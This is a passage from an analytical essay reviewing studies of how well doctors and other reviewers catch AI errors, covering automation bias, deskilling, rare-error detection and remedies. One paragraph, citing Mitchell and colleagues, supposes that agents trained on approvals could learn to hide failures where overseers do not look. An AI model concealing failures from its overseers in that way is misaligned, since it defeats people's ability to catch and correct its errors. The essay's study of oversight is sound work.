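On the knee scans, the AI's help raised the radiologists' accuracy from 76% to 77%, still three points below the AI alone. When they overrode the AI, they corrected 202 of its errors but replaced 238 of its right answers with wrong ones, a net loss of 36. They lost another ten in the few cases where they had first agreed with the AI and then changed their minds. The total loss of 46 right answers in 1,548 decisions accounts for the three-point gap.

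The radiologists in this study rarely changed their minds. They kept their initial answer 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Because they had started out wrong more often than the AI, this reluctance to change hurt their accuracy. Campagner and colleagues describe results like this as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but these radiologists don't seem to have been deferring to the AI.

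Doctors also kept most of their wrong answers in the other three data sets where the AI was stronger, though less often. Committing to an answer first may have made them reluctant to change it. A radiologist who opens a finished draft hasn't committed to an answer, and may make the opposite mistake of approving too much. The knee study also used a simulated AI, whose errors may have differed from a real system's.

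The endoscopy data are more encouraging. Twenty-one specialists judged video clips of abnormal growths in the bowel with a real AI tool, and the combination was more accurate than the specialists or the tool alone. When the specialists overrode the tool, they were right nearly four times as often as they were wrong. But the specialists alone were more accurate than the tool, so the data don't show that a weaker reviewer can improve a stronger AI's results.

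None of the other data sets shows that either. Doctors working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven, and in all three the doctors alone were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. The largest gain came from spinal X-rays, where doctors scored 79%, the AI 78% and the pair 88%, although that study had only 288 decisions. The pair never beat the AI in the four data sets where the AI was clearly better than the doctors. Seven data sets are not many, but their results are consistent with the 2024 meta-analysis.

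### Why good advice may not help

In the CheXpert study, which Autor and Manyika used as a warning about poorly designed tools, the radiologists did change their minds, but on average this didn't make them more accurate. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from the records of 324 patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, CheXpert's predictions or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

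CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the tool's. The clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, reduced their error by about 4%. Both the predictions and the history were therefore useful to the radiologists, but they combined the two badly.

The average stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the predictions when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave an intermediate one. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes in how the radiologists updated their beliefs.

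One mistake the radiologists made was to give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. By itself, this would only have made the AI's predictions less helpful than they could have been. The more damaging mistake was to treat those predictions as independent evidence when they came from the same image. Suppose a hazy patch convinces a radiologist that pneumonia is four times as likely as not, a probability of 80%. The AI's prediction is based on the same patch and provides evidence of the same strength. A radiologist who counts that as new evidence multiplies the odds to sixteen to one, or 94%. If the AI detected nothing else, the probability is still 80%.

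Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of a radiologist and the AI tool CheXpert would be 88% accurate, compared with 85% for CheXpert alone. Accuracy here means the chance that a patient who has a condition gets a higher score than one who doesn't. With real radiologists, the best policy was usually to give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who had not seen its prediction. A hospital that sends its uncertain scans to a radiologist might therefore do better to withhold the AI's prediction.

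CheXpert, which dates from 2019, supplies only a list of probabilities, whereas a language model can discuss a case. Everett, Bunning, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and colleagues at several American hospitals used this ability in a 2026 trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its conclusions with the clinician's, and criticise both. Clinicians could then ask it questions. Seventy clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, after being randomly assigned to see the AI's opinion first or to give their own first.

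| Who gave the opinion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who gave their own opinion, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is close to the median.) Both groups did much better with the AI, but neither outperformed it. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Still, the design seems to have mattered, since an earlier trial that used the same cases with an ordinary version of GPT-4 found no significant improvement in physicians' scores.

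The clearest evidence on the effect of a second opinion comes from the clinicians who answered first. After seeing the AI's analysis, they improved their choice of final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made it worse in 12. But they were receiving a second opinion stronger than their own, whereas a person who reviews a better AI's work is adding a weaker one.

The AI's diagnoses were also less independent of the clinician's than they appeared. Everett and colleagues found in a sample of 58 cases that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's suggested diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and only 3% of the time when it hadn't. Agreement between the two was therefore weak evidence that either was right.

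### When the AI checks the person

AI can also review people's work, rather than the other way around. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the primary care. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read their notes during a visit and warn them about possible mistakes.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an AI decision-support tool. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for 14 days. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and found that officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 71% higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan.

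Patients in the AI group did no better. Treatment failed in 2.2% of them and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

One reason may be that officers often didn't fully follow sound advice in serious warnings. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these warnings and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only about 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in just 28%. Even if officers had followed the advice more often, the main result might not have changed much, since about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure.

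Ranji cited this trial when warning that better processes don't guarantee healthier patients. Most of the other experiments here, including both diagnosis studies, measured only scores, not later outcomes.

In advertising, letting AI modify experts' work seems to have made it worse. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes how researchers compared visual ads made by experts, experts' ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. The fully AI-made ads for beauty products increased clicks by 19% in an online trial, according to Kahn's *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?* (2025). The experts' ads that AI had modified did worse than the unmodified ones. An earlier summary, *The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), reported only that the modified ads didn't outperform the experts' originals.

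As Kahn points out, this study had no group in which AI made the ad and an expert then edited it. It therefore didn't test keeping a human in the loop, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against doing so. It does count against the idea that any mixture of human and AI work must be better than either alone. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* adds that the edited ads often lost credibility, perhaps because the changes didn't fit the original. It also reports that disclosing AI's involvement cut clicks by about 31.5% compared with unlabelled human ads. The AI's advantage therefore depended on customers not knowing that AI was involved, which is much less of a concern when AI reads a brain scan.

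### Where people did add something

The best evidence for real gains comes from people who could talk to the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked first alone and then with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimated that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16, so both models augmented people's performance. There was also synergy with GPT-4o, because people working with it did better than GPT-4o alone.

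People improved even on questions that the model couldn't solve by itself, so they had not simply copied its answers. Using GPT-4o, they went from a wrong answer to a right one on an estimated 29% of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6%. Some people were consistently better than others at working with AI, and they weren't always the ones who did best alone. They tended to be good at working out what information the model already had and what they needed to give it.

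Much of this may depend on conversation. In a second set of data, 1,621 people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. They gained only where the AI was right, and they achieved 21% to 38% of the improvement available to someone who always knew which answer to choose. Approving a finished draft is more like receiving this one-way advice than having a conversation.

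Both models came out in 2024 and are far behind today's best. A person has more room to improve on a model that gets 29% of the questions wrong than on one that gets 3% wrong, so the gains could shrink or vanish with a newer model. But newer models might also be easier to work with and give clearer explanations. The data can't show which possibility is right. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what makes professional work hard.

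People also beat a stronger AI in a game about managing stock when they could see its advice. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants ordered a product over many rounds without knowing how much customers would want or whether every shipment would arrive. Scores depended on profit. With recommendations from a standard formula, people scored 0.466. An AI agent using the same formula scored 0.482 by itself. When people saw the AI's recommendation and reasoning before deciding, they scored 0.534.

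They did well partly because they noticed what the AI missed, such as an order that was never going to arrive. They also saw what happened after each decision and could adjust, unlike a radiologist who never learns how a patient fared. These conditions gave them a fair chance of meeting the test of human correction, or at least its equivalent for decisions about quantities.

The game also tested a version of the middle position, in which the AI placed the orders and people could give it general guidance every four rounds. This scored 0.464, no better than leaving the AI alone and clearly worse than letting people make each decision. The result is some evidence against moving people from single decisions to oversight of the whole system. But it comes from one classroom experiment with three scenarios, and advising an AI every few rounds differs from auditing thousands of its past decisions.

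### What the averages leave out about rare failures

These experiments are poorly suited to testing whether a reviewer protects against rare disasters, which is the main reason many people want one. The AI was wrong in 20% of the knee decisions and 27% of the endoscopy decisions, so doctors saw an error every four or five cases. If software misreads one scan in 1,000, a radiologist who checks 50 a day will see an error about once in 20 working days. The radiologist might not catch errors that rare as often as the doctors in these studies caught more frequent ones.

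Most of the trials are also too small to contain many rare failures. Everett and colleagues analysed 254 cases. An AI that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases would have about a 78% chance of making none in a sample of that size. Even the Kenyan trial recorded only 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, none of which reviewers attributed to the tool. Its researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

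A rare catch can matter a great deal to a patient and still barely change an average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest. Njeri says the child "would have just gone home" without AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One such baby among 10,000 patients would change the rate of treatment failure by 0.01 percentage points. In this case the AI caught what a person would have missed, but a rare catch by a person would be just as hard to see in a trial's results.

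As at hospital B, whether review helps also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Review improves the overall result if the errors it fixes would have done more total harm than the errors it causes. On the knee scans, doctors made 203 right changes to the AI's answers and 249 wrong ones, including cases where the doctor and the AI had first agreed. The benefit of review would have equaled its harm if the errors it fixed were, on average, about 23% more serious than the ones it caused.

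The published counts don't separate missed injuries from false alarms, so they can't show which way the knee radiologists' changes went. Weighting errors by harm could also make review look worse, because a radiologist who overrules the software's correct warning of a bleed could cause a patient's death.

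## Can people catch the errors that matter, and keep the skill to do so?

Reviewers need attention and expertise to catch rare errors. Attention tends to fade over long runs of correct output, and reviewers may be using their expertise less and less.

### How a reviewer misses an error

Suppose again that the software reports no bleeding on a scan that shows a thin line of blood along the edge of the brain. To catch the mistake, the radiologist has to search the image properly, recognise the line as blood, trust that reading over the software's, and change the report. Each step can fail in a different way.

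People search less carefully when they rarely find errors. If the last 500 reports were right, the radiologist has searched 500 scans without finding anything to correct, so it is natural to search the next one faster. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* that a malfunction is especially hard to detect in a system that has worked flawlessly until then.

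Anchoring affects how the radiologist interprets the image. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. A radiologist who has just read "no bleeding" may look for reasons to agree and dismiss the line as a flaw in the image.

Even a radiologist who recognises the blood may defer to the software. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Anchoring can happen with any answer seen first, including a colleague's, but automation bias depends on the authority people give the machine.

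The last step can fail through approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many similar permission requests stop looking closely at them. Mitchell and colleagues describe this among users of AI agents. Approving usually takes a click, while rejecting means working out what should happen instead.

People with too much to check tend to check something easier instead. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies found that chatbot users took fluent prose or citations as signs of accuracy. These shortcuts usually work, so people keep using them, but they don't help when an agent departs from its plan.

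Experience offers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI was simulated and its errors were unusually common, so these percentages may not hold in a clinic.

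### Why rarer errors are harder to police

When errors are rare, even an excellent reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose software produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones. The reviewer catches 90 errors and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4% of the flags are correct. The table shows results for the same reviewer with better and worse software.

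| Errors in 100,000 outputs | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.4% |

Whether this reviewer is useful depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag prompts a second look, someone has to re-examine 2,088 outputs, about 23 for each error caught. That could be worth the effort when an error can be fatal.

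If the flag instead replaces the output with the reviewer's own answer, the result is much worse. On a yes-or-no question, every false alarm then turns a right answer into a wrong one. The software alone would have made 100 errors, but with the reviewer there are 2,008, made up of ten missed errors and 1,998 new ones. This reviewer spots nine errors in ten and still fails the test of human correction by a wide margin. (With open-ended work the damage may be smaller, since a reviewer who rewrites a good paragraph can produce another good paragraph.)

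The second reader must be accurate too. If they uphold 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, the pair fixes 81 errors and creates about 40, which leaves 59 errors instead of 100. If they uphold more than about 4% of the false flags, the pair creates more errors than it fixes. An output that wrongly looks suspicious to one radiologist will often look suspicious to another, so a further test, such as another kind of scan, may be more useful than another opinion on the same image.

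A reviewer can also raise fewer false alarms by becoming more reluctant to flag anything, but will then miss more errors. In a standard model of detection, right and wrong outputs vary in how suspicious they look, following two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under that model, if this reviewer became reluctant enough for half the flags to be correct, the number of errors caught would fall from 90 to about 52. A reviewer who keeps hearing that flags were mistaken may become more reluctant without deciding to.

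All of this assumes that the reviewer stays equally sharp as errors become rarer, which is optimistic.

### Doctors whose AI got steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when an AI starts to fail. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. With the last ten sounds, they also showed a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

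Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others classified the sound on their own, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI. It also let the researchers measure how well people did without the AI.

Participants got 81% of the first ten sounds right, when the AI was right 90% of the time, and 58% of the last ten. The AI's bad advice probably caused the drop, because participants' unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly, which suggests the later sounds were no harder. They rejected some of the bad advice, and after the first ten sounds they were more accurate than the AI, but less accurate than they had been before seeing its answers. Participants therefore did worse than the AI alone while it was reliable, and corrected only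 some of its errors once it wasn't.

Cognitive forcing, which here meant having people answer before they saw the AI's answer, didn't help. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten sounds. People who had answered first ended up right on 52% of them, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. So people who had already thought about a sound still agreed with the AI's wrong answer nearly half the time.

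After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants may have doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI, because their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The knee radiologists in the study by Campagner and colleagues, by contrast, kept most of their wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that the heart-sound participants were less confident, since nearly half had no professional experience and on average they rated their skill at the task as middling. If so, no single instruction, such as "trust the AI less", would suit both groups.

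In the experiment, the AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline, and nobody can separate the effect of the mismatched traces from that of the wrong answers. The participants also had no patient in front of them. But the test was easier than real oversight in one way, because the AI's error rate ranged from one case in ten to every case. Doctors who mostly overlook a failure that large are unlikely to notice that an error rate has risen from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such changes than a doctor under time pressure, because they can compare results across many patients.

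### Doctors trained to question the AI

Training seems an obvious remedy, and Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors who had received AI training. The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

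| | Recommendations without inserted errors | Errors inserted in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores averaged 14 points across all six cases (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20). If the bad advice did harm only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% in both groups did.

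The trial's conclusion is that automation bias caused this gap, but some of it probably has another cause. Good advice helps doctors, so a physician who recognised and ignored the flawed recommendations would still score lower than one who received sound ones. To measure the harm from bad advice, the trial would have needed a third group working without AI. The heart-sound experiment had such a baseline, and people still did worse with bad advice than with no advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training don't make doctors immune to automation bias, but without an untrained group it can't show whether training helps.

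In the second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to help doctors decide which recommendations to question. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports results for 72 physicians who assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. All the physicians had at least ten hours of training in using language models, according to the trial's entry on the clinical trials website DecenTrialz. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a green, amber or red light that rated how accurate the recommendation was likely to be.

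The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. A red light directed the physician's attention and also gave new evidence that the recommendation was wrong, because the rating for each case averaged the assessments of three language models from different families. The researchers call the cues a behavioural nudge, which describes only the effect on attention. The trial can't show whether physicians reasoned more carefully or deferred to the light. If they deferred, their success depended on how good the three models were at assessing the recommendations.

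The form of an AI's explanation also affects whether people catch its errors. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases with a language model's help. A step-by-step explanation improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps readers have more chances to notice a mistake when they can follow each step, and a list can look thorough even when it omits the right answer.

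Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell from the physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the consultation, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the physicians would have caught.

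### Overseers who ignore advice without correcting it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow machines too readily. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people mostly didn't follow the machine, but they still failed to correct its discrimination.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a borrowed sum to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

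Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with the fair AI and some with the generic AI. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the AI altogether. Most would have earned more by following it every time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice."

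But the advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals followed the two systems equally often, so they were not giving the discriminatory one extra scrutiny.

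A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes the same way. Suppose an AI's bias toward men raises a man's chance of being chosen over an equally good woman from 50% to 55%. Across 1,000 such choices, men get 550 jobs and women 450. An overseer who makes 12 of those choices cannot see the pattern, and might sincerely report having ignored the AI.

Unlike the heart-sound participants, who mostly didn't know that anything was wrong, the professionals knew because the researchers had told them. But their pay rewarded performance and not fairness. In interviews afterwards, 13 volunteers said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A warning on the screen isn't enough, so a company that wants its recruiters to correct discrimination has to tell them so and reward them for it.

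EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such feedback would address the problem of seeing only 12 cases, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

These experiments lasted hours at most, while a reviewer may do the job for years. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how long-term supervision affects the people who run automated plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

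Taking over requires skill, but skill fades without use, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. Taking over also requires a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment, which people acquire by controlling it. Bainbridge pointed out that takeovers tend to happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than before. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

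Automation can leave people out of practice, unaware of the situation, or both, as happened to the pilots of Air France Flight 447. Awareness is easier to restore than skill. A radiologist who has lost track of a case can reread the scan, but one who can no longer recognise a faint bleed may need months of practice.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually run it by hand and drew their judgement from that experience, which their successors would lack. Radiologists in 2026 learned to read scans largely by reading them, and students who learn by approving drafts may not learn to read them as well. Deskilling, strictly speaking, is the loss of a skill, whereas these students might never acquire it, so a study of experienced doctors can't detect the problem.

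Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in operator training. Few organisations would buy reliable software and then spend more on training the people whose work it took over.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most cited evidence of deskilling from modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

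*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four centres in Poland. All had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, after which the date of each examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

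The study's design can't prove that AI erodes doctors' skills, though newspapers and researchers often cite it as proof. It had no comparison group of endoscopists who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier endoscopists might have examined each patient less thoroughly, and the study had no data on how long the examinations took.

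The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a clear fall after adjusting for age and sex. But they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

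The examinations with AI provide another reason for caution. In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. If dependence on the AI had been the only problem, switching it on should have returned detection to at least its earlier level. It didn't, which suggests that the patients or the workload had changed as well.

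Even if AI caused the whole fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when they work without it. That would be no better for the patients they examine, but a lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

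A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 looked for a lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often an examination found at least one polyp, or growth, of five millimetres or more. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the different results don't come from rival camps.)

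| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After it was gone, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. Three of the experienced endoscopists had improved and three had got worse.

Pedersen and colleagues explain why the two studies are compatible. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. AI could make people less careful on the days it is off, yet have no effect after they stop using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of endoscopists who had AI for some examinations over three years, in which detection without it did not decline.

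However, the Norwegian result is weaker than it looks. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. For the inexperienced group, about a year and a half passed between the first and third phases. Trainees would normally improve in that time, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Their patients in the last phase were also older and more often had symptoms, which may have affected the detection rate. Three of the seven endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

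These studies make a temporary decline in skill plausible but don't prove a permanent one. None lasted long enough, or began early enough in doctors' training, to test Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply a stronger version of Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user approves more of them with less scrutiny. The user also does less of the underlying work, so their critical thinking and knowledge of the subject decline, which makes the next review worse. Meanwhile, the agent improves, so the problems that arise are rarer and harder.

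They add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it to train the next version. But a tired user approves quickly when an explanation is smooth and confident. Training on those approvals may unintentionally produce agents whose explanations are even smoother and easier to skim, and users who examine them even less. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect might also hide its failures there.

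Some parts of this argument have much more support than others. There is reasonably good experimental evidence that people are poor at catching an AI's errors. The Polish study supports the claim that they get worse with use, but the Norwegian trial mostly counts against it. Both studied doctors who do the work themselves with AI's help, not people who supervise an agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, but this may show only that they were doing less of the work at the time. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues describe it as potential.

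They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second point is stronger, because a programmer who spends six months learning where an agent tends to go wrong may find that the next version goes wrong somewhere else. But programmers do seem to change how they supervise. The experienced users in Anthropic's study gave Claude Code more freedom but also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had not simply become passive.

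Better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, according to Mitchell and colleagues. A tired reviewer has to read the explanation too, and it can bias the reviewer's judgment. Radiologists showed this bias when they followed wrong advice more often if it came as a list of diagnoses.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies, some that developers would build into the software and others that employers would organise. They call for researchers to evaluate these remedies, and the results so far are mixed.

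Deliberate friction slows the reviewer down at the moments that matter. The software might ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind, or block a risky step until the reviewer has chosen among several options. The version with the most direct evidence here has people answer before they see the AI's answer. It didn't help with heart sounds, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first scored about the same as those who saw the AI's opinion first. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing could reduce overreliance on AI, so the technique may work for some tasks and people. Users may also dislike the designs that reduce overreliance.

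Asking for extra effort only on particular cases looks more promising. The traffic lights in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, whereas having doctors answer before they see the recommendation takes the same effort on every case, including the great majority that need none. But a person or system must first identify the doubtful cases.

Employers can also plant known errors in the AI's output, see whether the reviewer catches them, and remove any that get through before they do harm. If one report in 1,000 is wrong and a hospital plants errors in ten more, the radiologist has eleven errors to find instead of one, and so more reason to keep looking. The hospital also learns what share of errors the radiologist catches, which it couldn't measure from real errors alone because they are too rare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing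 a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a hospital can only plant errors it has thought of, so a good score is little evidence that the radiologist would catch errors nobody foresaw. Staff may also reasonably see the practice as surveillance, especially if the scores appear in their performance reviews.

Breaks and rotation between tasks are meant to limit fatigue, and they don't depend on the reviewer noticing a problem. This matters because people are poor judges of their own oversight, as suggested by the 42 heart-sound participants who didn't spontaneously mention the AI's decline. Mitchell and colleagues don't say how often people should rotate, and the right interval probably differs between approving a coding agent's requests and reading scans.

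The last remedy is to have people regularly do the work without AI. The colonoscopy studies bear on this, although neither set out to test it. In the Polish study, AI was off for almost half of the examinations in the second period, yet the endoscopists' detection rate without it still fell. If AI caused that fall, occasional days without it are not enough to keep people at their best. The Norwegian endoscopists, who worked without AI again for a long stretch, performed about as well as before. Longer blocks of unaided work might therefore be better than alternating days, but that is a guess from two studies with different measures and patients.

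Practice without AI can also put patients at risk. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and in 31.9% before they had it, so a trainee who practises unaided may miss growths that the software would have marked. A radiologist can avoid this trade-off by reading a scan alone before looking at the software's answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this routine may help preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes longer and did not improve accuracy in their experiment.

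## Can other checks take the reviewer's place?

A radiologist's attention fades over a long run of correct reports, but a computer applies a test the same way every time. If an automated test could show whether an AI's answer was right, nobody would need to review the answer. How close an organisation can get to this depends on the task. The table lists five kinds of intellectual task, starting with the one that needs a reviewer least.

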